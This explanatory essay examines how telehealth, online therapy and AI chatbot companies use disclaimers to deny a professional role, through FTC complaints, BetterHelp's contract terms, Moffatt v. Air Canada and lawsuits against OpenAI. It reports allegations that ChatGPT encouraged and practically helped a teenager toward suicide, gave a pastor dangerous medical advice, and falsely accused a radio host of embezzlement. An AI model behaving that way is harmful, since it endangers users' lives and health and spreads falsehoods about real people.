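# Platforms that disclaim responsibility for the services their AI mediates

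## How these services are built and why companies deny a professional role

Online therapy companies, telehealth sellers and the makers of AI companions and AI advice tools often tell users that they are only a platform, an intermediary that connects users with a service someone or something else provides. This claim usually comes with a role disclaimer, a statement that the company does not act as a doctor, therapist, lawyer or other professional. The online therapy company BetterHelp, for example, has one in its contract terms. These statements matter because much of US law attaches duties to whoever provides a professional service. A company that does not provide the service may escape those duties, even if it wrote the advertisement, designed the questionnaire and took the payment.

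### From the advertisement to the monthly charge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer-protection agency, sued Hims & Hers, a large US telehealth company, in July 2026. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes what happens when a patient who wants medication for anxiety clicks on one of the company's advertisements. She answers 5 to 15 questions about what she is looking for, opens an account, and then answers another 25 to 50 about her medical history. The site shows her a treatment that a clinician might prescribe, with a price (in one version for anxiety and depression, $147 every three months), and takes her card details. A doctor or nurse practitioner then reviews her answers. Most states do not require a live conversation, and the FTC alleges that most patients get no consultation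 of any kind. If the clinician prescribes something, Hims & Hers charges the card, sends the prescription to a pharmacy and starts a subscription that renews until the patient cancels.

The company controls nearly all of this. It runs the advertising and, according to the FTC, had the final say over posts by the influencers it paid. It runs the intake form and supplies the medical record system, and the patient can contact the clinician only through its site or app. Often it also owns the pharmacy. Hims & Hers wrote in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report to investors, that pharmacies it wholly owns fill most of the prescriptions. But the decision to prescribe formally belongs to clinicians who work with separate medical groups, which doctors own.

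Other sellers run much less of the service themselves. In *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'*, a *Time* magazine article, Semuels (2026) interviewed a founder who started his first telehealth site at 18. Networks of doctors now contract with such sites, so a founder needs only a website and some marketing. MEDVi, which markets compounded weight-loss drugs (versions that a specialist pharmacy mixes itself), is an extreme case. The trade publication *Drug Discovery and Development* reported that MEDVi's founder built the company with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services, and left the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance to two outside firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health.

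Hims & Hers, which owns a pharmacy, and MEDVi, which owns little more than a brand, can both say that somebody else provides the medical care. A patient can therefore learn almost nothing from that statement about who controls each part of the service.

### The same chain with no licensed person in it

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship or for role-play. Several parties help create one. A model maker trains the underlying language model. A site operator runs the app, writes standing instructions for the model, chooses the safety filters and charges for subscriptions. The operator may be the model maker or may rent the model from another company. On many sites, a user then creates the character by supplying a name, a picture, a short description and an opening greeting. Users of Character.AI have made fictional doctors this way. A different user chats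 with the character, and the model generates each reply from the description, the conversation so far and its training.

Telehealth services involve a named, licensed clinician who owes the patient a duty, whatever the platform disclaims. AI companion services have no equivalent person, so if a character claims to be a psychiatrist, the patient has no real psychiatrist to complain about. The site operator can point to the user who wrote the character, though that user wrote perhaps a paragraph and none of the replies. The model maker can point to the operator's instructions.

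The word "intermediary" fits AI companions badly. A telehealth company uses it to point to the professional who serves the user, but a companion company has no such professional. Its disclaimer has to claim instead that the user received no professional service at all. The same is true of AI advisory products, which are chatbots or tools that give health, legal or similar advice on a user's own situation. These usually involve fewer parties than companions do, because no other user has written a character.

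### The rule that makes the denial necessary

In telehealth, the denial has a respectable origin. Many US states have a corporate practice of medicine rule, which bars companies not owned by doctors from practising medicine or employing doctors to practise it. California courts have enforced a version since the late 1920s. In a March 2026 brief to a state appeal court, the California Attorney General (2026) reviewed the reasons for the rule. Courts thought it wrong for a "middleman" to profit by stepping between doctor and patient. Licensing also depends on an individual's qualifications and conduct, which makes it hard to apply to a corporation. The most common worry is divided loyalty, because a doctor who answers to a commercial employer may have to choose between the employer and the patient.

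Investors still wanted to put money into medicine, and doctors wanted help with the business side. The health care industry met both needs with the management services organisation, as Duquesne Law's *Medical, Inc* explains. In this arrangement, a doctor owns a professional corporation, which engages the clinicians and treats the patients. Investors own a separate management company, which handles non-clinical work, such as marketing, software and billing, for a fee. Most telehealth companies use this model, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *Telehealth’s Weight-Loss Boom and the Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026).

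Hims & Hers has described its version of this arrangement to investors. Doctors are the sole owners of its "Affiliated Medical Groups". The company helped set up the groups specifically to treat patients who come through its platform, and they have no other business. It is their exclusive administrator, under contracts that generally run for an initial ten years. It bills the patients, collects a fixed fee from each group and offers the groups a line of credit. The groups keep control of clinical decisions and set their own fee schedules.

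The best evidence that the rule shapes this arrangement comes from the United Kingdom and Ireland, which have no equivalent prohibition. Hims & Hers employs doctors there directly through its subsidiaries. In the United States, where its business is similar, the company acts as an administrator for doctors and wrote that it does not employ them "because of the restrictions".

The statement "we are not a medical provider" can therefore be both true and legally necessary. The California statute reproduced in the Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* makes it an offence to practise medicine, or claim to practise it, without a licence. A management company that told Californians "we are your doctor" would come close to admitting that offence. Even the FTC's lawyers pleaded, as a fact, that Hims & Hers is not a medical provider and acts as an intermediary.

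A given company may still overstep its permitted role. The Medical Board's guidance prohibits management companies from "arranging for, advertising, or providing medical services", and arranging and advertising is largely what many telehealth sellers do. Courts do not have to follow the guidance, but they take it seriously. The Attorney General described "captive" practices, in which a doctor owns the corporation on paper but the management company can replace that doctor with another of its choice. A California trial court found one contract of that kind unlawful, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026, according to Watkins, Saran and Franco (2026), *California Attorney General Files Amicus Brief Scrutinizing Continuity Agreements*. Hims & Hers warns investors that a regulator could accuse it of practising medicine.

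### Malpractice, licensing and device rules

Malpractice liability gives companies another reason to deny a professional role, and it applies to AI products as well. A malpractice claim generally requires a professional relationship. The patient has to show that the defendant owed the care a competent professional owes a patient, fell short of it, and caused harm as a result. If the company never entered that relationship, the claim is mainly against the clinician and the clinician's insurer. If a chatbot takes the clinician's place, there may be no obvious defendant.

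Licensing is another reason companies deny a professional role. A profession's board can suspend or revoke a licence, but it can't do this to a company that doesn't have one. The California Attorney General said that management companies can profit from health care without facing licensing requirements or professional discipline.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates, as medical devices, some software and AI tools that diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease (Horowitz, 2026, *Who oversees digital health?*). Whether a product falls under these rules depends on its intended use, which the agency infers from all the evidence, including the maker's own claims. A company that describes its chatbot as entertainment or general wellness is partly trying to keep that evidence from pointing to a medical use.

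Neither an AI company nor a telehealth seller may claim a licence it does not have. But the corporate practice rule also gives the telehealth seller a reason to keep itself separate from a real medical practice. An AI companion company has no such practice to separate itself from, so it is harder for the company to argue that the law forced it to deny a professional role.

### Who can respond

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition depends on professional status, so the agency can sue a company over what it told customers without first proving that the company practised medicine. Perrone (2026) reported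 for the Associated Press, in *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*, that the FTC has brought similar cases against more than half a dozen telehealth companies.

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer laws, and some can also enforce the corporate practice rule. California's attorney general can enforce both, and a state law from October 2025 added powers against private equity firms and hedge funds that interfere with doctors' judgment. States also join federal cases. In November 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that five more states had become co-plaintiffs against Hims & Hers.

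Professional licensing boards have the most power over individuals. A medical board can discipline a doctor who lets an unlicensed company use their licence, and can even revoke the licence, according to the California appeal court's opinion in *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000). This gives a board indirect power over a telehealth company, which depends on its doctors. A board has no such power when the service is a chatbot, because there is no doctor to discipline. The board or the state then has to proceed against the company itself, for instance for holding out, which means presenting oneself as licensed or qualified to practise a profession.

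The FDA has authority over drugs and medical devices, so it can act on what a company sells, whoever wrote the prescription. In February 2026 it sent MEDVi a warning letter accusing the company of misbranding compounded drugs. In an earlier letter, covered in PBS's *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies*, it objected to Hims & Hers' claims that its customised products contained the same active ingredient as approved drugs. A warning letter states the agency's position and invites a correction, but it is not a court ruling.

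Private claimants include patients and bereaved families, who usually want damages, as well as doctors and business rivals. In California, a physician group sued a competitor, Envision, under the state's unfair competition law, arguing that Envision's management contracts had turned supposedly independent doctors into "mere employees". Envision replied in part that the Medical Board should decide the question, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Other private claimants who ask a court to decide who is really practising medicine can expect the same argument.

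### How far a case gets, and what kind of win it is

Cases against these companies reach one of four levels of success, and news coverage tends to blur them.

A filed complaint establishes the least, because it contains only allegations and the defendant may dispute every one. Hims & Hers, for example, called the FTC's claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). The next stage is surviving a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then give the claimant a remedy. A claimant who survives the motion has shown that the theory is legally possible, but has not proved any of the facts.

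A case may also end in a settlement or a consent order, which is a binding settlement with an agency. In July 2025 the telehealth company NextMed agreed to pay $150,000 over FTC charges of hidden fees, fake testimonials and unproven weight-loss claims, according to the law firm Foley's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement*. Such orders usually contain no admission of wrongdoing, and no court rules on the theory, so the next company can still contest it. The highest level is a judgment on the merits, which a court gives after weighing the evidence or on undisputed facts. This label needs the most care, because a judgment may rest on a different legal theory. *Done Global Executives Sentenced to Prison in $90M Online Adderall Fraud Case* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the founder of the telehealth company Done Global received six years in prison in 2026, but the sentence was for unlawful distribution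 of Adderall, so it does little to support a consumer-protection theory.

These levels are not strictly ranked. A company can sign a consent order before any judge has read the complaint. That order matters more than a ruling on a motion to dismiss to customers who get refunds, though the ruling may matter more to a lawyer who wants to know whether the legal theory holds.

Tribunals sometimes reject a company's claim to be an intermediary. In 1938 a California corporation argued that it sought "merely to furnish competent physicians", whom it paid as independent contractors. The state's supreme court dismissed this as a "technical distinction", because the danger of divided loyalty was the same however the doctors were paid. Such a ruling can make the company answerable as a provider, but it requires a tribunal to look beyond the terms of the contracts.

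In other cases, the regulator wins without addressing whether the company has a professional role. The charges against NextMed concerned prices, reviews and advertising claims, and would have been the same whether NextMed was a clinic, a broker or simply a website. Such cases are usually easier to prove because the evidence is the company's own marketing, but they achieve less. The terms Foley describes cover money and future marketing, but don't settle who is responsible for a bad prescription.

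## What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A company that says it is only a platform is usually denying several things at once. These denials answer different legal claims, so the company can be right about one and still lose on another. Six denials are most common.

| Denial | Claims it might defeat | Claims it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| "We are not the professional" | Malpractice claims against the company; discipline by a licensing board | Claims about the company's own advertising, prices, data handling or software |
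| "The professional is not our agent" | Claims that the company must pay for a clinician's mistake | Claims about how the company chose or checked the clinician |
| "This is not advice" | Claims that require the user to have reasonably relied on an answer | Claims that the company designed the product badly |
| "This is fiction" | Claims that require a statement of fact, such as defamation | Claims that the conversation did harm whatever the user believed |
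| "Our liability is capped" | Part of the damages that a user who accepted the terms could recover | Penalties and orders that a regulator seeks; claims by people who accepted nothing |
| "The user broke our terms" | Some or all of the damages for an injury, if the misuse caused it | Deception that came before the misuse |

Some disclaimers work as contract terms. A cap on liability can bind a user who clicked to accept it without reading it, but it binds nobody else. Other disclaimers, such as "This is not advice", give the reader information, and they matter in court mainly because they affect what a reasonable person would have believed. Such a warning can therefore help a company defend against a claim by someone who never agreed to anything, provided that the person who read the answer also saw the warning.

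A defamation case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how a warning can help a platform by informing the user. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued in Georgia. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which warn that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Walters was not the user and had not accepted those terms. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but in May 2025 it ruled for OpenAI on the merits, partly because the journalist had seen the warnings and had soon established that the story was false. The court also had other grounds, so the ruling doesn't show that a warning alone is enough.

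Medical questions are a harder test of a disclaimer. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The journalist in the Walters case could check a story about a stranger, but a patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot often can't check the reply. The patient may also give a specific answer about their own body more weight than a general warning in the terms.

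A disclaimer that content is fiction, such as Character.AI's notice telling users to treat what its characters say as fiction, has a narrower use. It helps against a claim that a user took a false statement for a true one, but does little against a claim that months of conversation made a teenager dependent on the app, because people can know that a character is invented and still become attached to it.

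### BetterHelp's contract with its users

BetterHelp's *Terms and Conditions*, last updated on 31 July 2026, contain most of these denials. A user accepts the terms just by using the site.

BetterHelp's terms describe the therapists as independent providers who are "neither our employees nor agents nor representatives". This clause is a defense against claims that BetterHelp must pay for a therapist's negligence, as an employer ordinarily must. The terms also say that the company does not directly provide therapy and "is not a healthcare entity", which is a defense against claims that BetterHelp itself owed the user a professional's standard of care. Both statements describe how the business works, and a court can find them wrong.

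Even if both are correct, BetterHelp itself screens therapists and matches them with users. It requires therapists in the United States to be licensed and to have at least three years and 1,000 hours of experience. It chooses a therapist for each user with a formula that weighs several hundred inputs, including how long clients tend to stay with the therapist, the therapist's punctuality and other users' ratings. A user whose therapist turned out to be unlicensed could complain about BetterHelp's screening without arguing that BetterHelp practises therapy.

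A passage in capital letters comes close to "this is not advice". Under it, users must not delay seeing a doctor in person because of "information or advice" they received through the platform, and they should disregard anything a therapist tells them about which drugs to take. This is a sensible safety warning, since most therapists cannot prescribe, but it is an odd legal denial because the user has paid for a conversation with a therapist.

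The release is the broadest clause. "To the maximum extent permitted by law", users give up every claim against BetterHelp that results from the therapy or the platform, including claims over a therapist's opinions, advice and omissions. The opening phrase limits the release to what the law allows, and courts don't enforce every release. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required an incoming patient to sign. It reasoned that people who need medical care have no real power to bargain over such a term. A BetterHelp user could make a similar argument, but the contract specifies Delaware law, so the user might first have to argue about which state's law applies.

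BetterHelp also excludes indirect and punitive damages and limits its total liability to what the user paid in the 12 months before the claim. Someone who had paid $300 a month for four months could recover at most $1,200. On a literal reading, a user who cancelled and then waited more than a year to claim could recover nothing. This cap has little effect on a customer who only wants a recent payment back, but it matters to someone with a serious injury, whose losses have no connection to the subscription price.

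Users also confirm that they have not relied on any promise outside the agreement. On its face, this includes every promise in the advertisements that brought them to the site.

Finally, BetterHelp's contract sends most disputes to private arbitration, where someone the parties appoint decides the case instead of a judge. The default location is Wilmington, Delaware. Users give up the right to sue together in a class action. If one law firm brings 25 or more similar claims, they are grouped into batches of up to 100, with one arbitrator per batch. Users can still go to small claims court or sue over sexual assault or harassment, and new users can opt out of arbitration by writing to BetterHelp within 30 days.

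The arbitration clause probably does more than any of the denials to keep courts from ruling on BetterHelp's role. An arbitrator could decide that BetterHelp provides therapy, but arbitration is usually private and the decision would not bind the next arbitrator. Regulators don't have to arbitrate, so they are left to bring more of the cases that produce public rulings.

### BetterHelp's contract with its therapists

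The user terms present therapists as independent, but their contractual relationship with BetterHelp is more complicated. US therapists accept BetterHelp's *Independent Contractor Therapist Terms and Conditions* (2026), which is a contract with Uplift Behavioral Health P.C. and related entities (the "Group"). BetterHelp supplies the Group with technology, marketing, management and administration. It is not the therapists' direct counterparty, but it is a beneficiary of the contract "as applicable". This resembles the split between medical groups and management companies in telehealth.

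On paper, the Group therefore holds many of the powers over therapists. It sets their pay in a guide it can change at any time, it alone may bill clients, and it can stop sending a therapist new clients whenever it likes. A therapist who sees a client outside the platform needs a clinical reason, and the Group's clinical team decides whether the reason is good enough. If it isn't, the Group can end the contract and, where the law allows, withhold pay. Reviewers acting for the Group may read a therapist's messages with clients if the law permits or the client consents.

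Under BetterHelp's contract, therapists must normally provide all their services through its platform, follow its policies and use its features (including its AI tools) as it directs. BetterHelp can suspend their access without notice. During sessions, therapists must not work from a vehicle or with a child or pet in the room. They must also give clients one of the platform's disclaimers themselves, by telling them that the service is no substitute for meeting in person.

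Other terms support BetterHelp's account, though not by much. Therapists choose whether to accept work, how often to work and how to treat each client, and they may work elsewhere. The contract gives them "complete control over decisions requiring professional judgment", but a surgeon can have that control and still be a hospital's employee.

The contract contradicts itself on training. In one section, therapists affirm that neither the Group nor BetterHelp will give them training or instructions on how to do the work. In the next, they promise to follow all of the two companies' "protocols" and "instructions" and to complete any training the policies require. A lawyer could try to reconcile these terms by arguing that the training covers the platform and not therapy. The contract's description does not settle the question, so a court assessing the therapists' independence would have to look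 at what the training contains.

The two agreements also protect BetterHelp financially. The user releases BetterHelp from claims over therapy. The therapist promises to cover BetterHelp's losses if a client sues anyway, and to carry insurance for claims against both BetterHelp and the therapist. So even if an injured user wins despite the release, BetterHelp can try to recover its losses from the therapist.

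### Why a user's contract does not bind a regulator

None of these clauses stops a government agency from enforcing a statute, because the agency is not a party to the contract. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to arbitration in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). An employee of a restaurant chain had agreed to arbitrate any dispute, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law sued the chain over his dismissal. The Court allowed the agency to go to court and seek compensation for him, because "it goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

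Consumer-protection agencies are in the same position. They also seek remedies that a user could not sign away, such as an order governing how the company advertises to future customers. BetterHelp accepts part of this in its terms, which allow agencies to investigate and federal agencies to decide claims and award remedies. The FTC obtained an order against the company in 2023 despite the arbitration clause.

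State attorneys general can also sue in their own right. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states had not agreed to any terms that ChatGPT's users may have accepted.

A disclaimer can matter in a regulator's case, but only as information given to users. The company can argue that its notice corrected any false impression, and the regulator can reply that nobody saw it. Users who sue for themselves, unlike the regulator, are bound by the release, the liability cap and the arbitration clause unless a court or arbitrator refuses to enforce them.

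### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its own chatbot in a small Canadian case that lawyers now cite worldwide. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website while booking a flight. The chatbot suggested that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply afterwards, within 90 days, for the reduced bereavement fare. He also phoned the airline about bereavement fares, but there was no evidence that the employee told him he could claim after travelling, according to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him*.

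He applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after the flight. He kept writing to the airline until February 2023, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". According to Business Law Today, the employee also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct policy, and said that the airline had made a note to update the chatbot. Moffatt then claimed the difference between the fares, which Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* gives as $880. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

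The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently told him something untrue or misleading, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result (Sookman, 2024).

The airline argued that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", among which it included the chatbot. The tribunal said that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and noted that the airline had not explained why it thought it was free of liability. Accounts of the case often attribute the "separate legal entity" description to Air Canada itself, but it was the tribunal's account of where the airline's argument led.

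The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a page or the chatbot. The argument would have been surprising even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are routinely responsible for what their staff tell customers.

The tribunal rejected the other argument just as firmly. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, even though the chatbot had linked him to the right answer, and awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

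That second ruling hurts companies that keep their warnings on a separate page. But the case did not test a real disclaimer. Sookman pointed out that Air Canada apparently did not rely on any website terms that disclaimed liability. It also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it gave up the chance to argue that it had tested the chatbot with reasonable care. The chatbot reportedly did not use AI, so the decision applied old rules about programmed machines. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts. A company that showed "this chatbot can be wrong, check the fare page" directly above the answer would have a better argument than Air Canada had, though it might still lose.

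### OpenAI's argument that a user broke its terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him practical help.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, arguing first that ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company said in its filing that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

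OpenAI's filing also attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). OpenAI's terms require users to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

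If someone is hurt while using a ladder as a bridge, the manufacturer can similarly argue that nobody should use a ladder that way, and a court may reduce or refuse the damages. But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse that they can foresee. This is a problem for OpenAI, because its rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that it foresaw that someone might. The 100 referrals support OpenAI on causation, since they show that ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Raine towards help, but they also suggest that the system was detecting the danger while the conversations went on.

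The terms are not much use as a contract here either. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and Raine's parents are suing partly over their own loss. OpenAI can more plausibly make the factual argument that Raine's own conduct contributed to what happened, which it could do without any terms of use.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits over deaths, recommended San Francisco as the venue, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. The *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, a group on the plaintiffs' side, says the cases all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. KQED's *Families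 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still fighting OpenAI in the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026. For now the breach-of-terms argument is only a defence that OpenAI has raised.

### How often models warn users

Companies that rely on "this is not advice" often put the statement in their terms, but their chatbots may not include it in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include such statements when answering medical questions. They collected 500 questions based on what people search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 to 2025 each question three times. They also showed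 image-reading models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?".

In the study, an answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated its own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the written questions from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1% of answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.8%.

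The trend is clear, but its starting point is weak because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. Across all the models and years, disclaimers were more common for symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%) than for emergencies (4.8%) or medication (2.5%). Safety doesn't seem to explain that order, since a wrong answer about a drug interaction can do harm within hours.

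The image results need more caution. Sharma and colleagues reported that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But in their results, Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A plain average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the 1.05% figure does not fit the paper's detailed results. The decline at OpenAI is easier to trust. Disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% to 1.7% and then to zero across three versions of GPT-4o released in 2024.

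Models that read images more accurately also tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of -0.64). Developers may have dropped the warnings as the models improved. Greater accuracy gives some reason to drop warnings about mistakes, but the disclaimers also covered the model's lack of a licence, which accuracy doesn't change. We can't tell from the correlation why the warnings disappeared, and developers don't publish enough about their training to settle the question.

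A lawyer could draw only limited conclusions from the audit. It tested the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any standing notice that a consumer app displays around the chat. It also did not count "see your doctor" as a disclaimer, so a model could score zero while giving cautious answers. The tested models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether warnings change what people do

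Users can easily miss a warning in the terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Their agreement might have counted as consent to an ordinary contract term, but it would be poor evidence that they knew what the terms contained.

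Warnings inside the answer work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. The wording also matters, as an impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

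This statement expressed doubt about a particular answer, but most legal disclaimers are general and don't identify which answers are doubtful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a general disclaimer with 400 people, who answered logic problems and estimation tasks alone before seeing a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw different aids, such as highlighting on the uncertain parts. The aids reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

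In its defence, a company can fairly cite these results to show that a visible warning has some effect. It will find it harder to argue that the warning enabled users to protect themselves, particularly if they were ill or frightened when they read it. Neither experiment tested people who were ill or frightened, or people who had talked to the same chatbot every day for months.

### The case for keeping disclaimers

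Companies still have reason to keep these statements, because some of them give users information they need. In its terms, BetterHelp tells people in an emergency to call their local emergency number, and tells people who need a document for court-ordered therapy not to sign up. Someone who reads this before paying can avoid a wasted subscription or a dangerous delay in getting help.

The law can also make a denial necessary, as the corporate practice of medicine rule does for telehealth companies. New York and California require operators of AI companions to tell users, in certain circumstances, that they are not talking to a human. A company that removed every such notice to look less evasive could break those laws and would make users more likely to mistake a chatbot for a professional.

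Sharma and colleagues recommend that models include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the question. The second recommendation has better support than the first. Putting the same sentence under answers about vitamins and chest pain doesn't help the user see which is more serious. A warning that appears with the answer about chest pain, and says what the chatbot cannot assess and whom to call, at least gives the user something to act on. It would also be better evidence for the company than a line in its terms, because the company could show that the warning was on the user's screen when they had to decide what to do.

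## Misleading claims by online health companies

The FTC's cases against Hims & Hers, BetterHelp and NextMed all alleged that the company had deceived its customers.

### The test for deception

The FTC's test comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a congressional committee, now known as the Policy Statement on Deception. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook, calls it the modern view of the law and quotes its three elements:

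1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer decides or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone suffered an actual injury, as Fair (2019) noted in an outline of advertising law. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company can mislead people by implication or by leaving something out.

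A company breaks the FTC's rule against deceptive advertising if its advertisement misleads a significant minority of reasonable people. If the company aims the advertisement at a particular group, such as people with a serious illness, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

It is rarely hard to show that a claim is material. According to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, the FTC presumes that an express claim is material, because the advertiser would not have made it without hoping to influence buyers. Boasts such as "We're the best ever!" do not count, since nobody relies on them. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, gave the cost of a service as an example of information presumed material. A company that advertises a free consultation will therefore struggle to argue that "free" did not matter.

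### How the overall impression is judged

The FTC looks at an advertisement as a whole, so a company can break the rule even if every sentence is true. The food company Kraft once advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and mentioned how much calcium children need. The milk claim was true, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although some of them gave the correct percentage in a line of small text. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in 1992.

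Fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline because a reasonable consumer may read only the prominent parts of an advertisement. A company that puts the attractive claim in large type and the qualifications in small type usually knows which of them people will read.

A disclosure can still work if people will notice it and it only narrows the claim. A reader who sees "free delivery" with "on orders over $50" beside it, in type of a similar size, can understand the offer. A disclosure that contradicts the claim is much harder to defend. If a company promises a free consultation in its headline but states in small text that most customers will not speak to anyone, a reader who sees both has to guess which is true. If a misleading headline brought the customer to the site, the FTC can treat that first contact as deceptive even if the customer learns the truth before paying.

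None of the three elements depends on whether the seller is a professional, so a disclaimer about the company's role helps only if it corrects the specific point that people misunderstood. If a company put "We are not a medical provider" above a button marked "Pay $0 today", customers still wouldn't know when they would be charged.

### Three promises by Hims & Hers

The FTC concedes that Hims & Hers acts as an intermediary, but this weakens its case only slightly, because its counts concern promises and charges that it attributes to Hims & Hers itself. Everything that follows is an allegation on which no court has ruled.

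An online advertisement for Hims & Hers invited people to "start your free consult" and "connect with a vetted provider online". Other pages offered a "free provider diagnosis", or a care plan that was "right for you". According to the complaint, most customers got no consultation, even through messages, and learned what the clinician had prescribed only after paying. One person wrote in a mental health assessment that they were open to medication but wanted more information. The company charged them $147 for three months of Lexapro, an antidepressant.

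The company's last sign-up screen also made promises about payment. It displayed "Due Now $0", a button marked "Pay $0 today" and the line "You will only be charged if prescribed". This is the hardest part of the FTC's case to decide, because the line was literally accurate. The charge did follow a prescription. The small text under the button also told customers that, if a clinician prescribed medication, they were buying "an automatically-renewing subscription", so a careful reader could have worked out what would happen.

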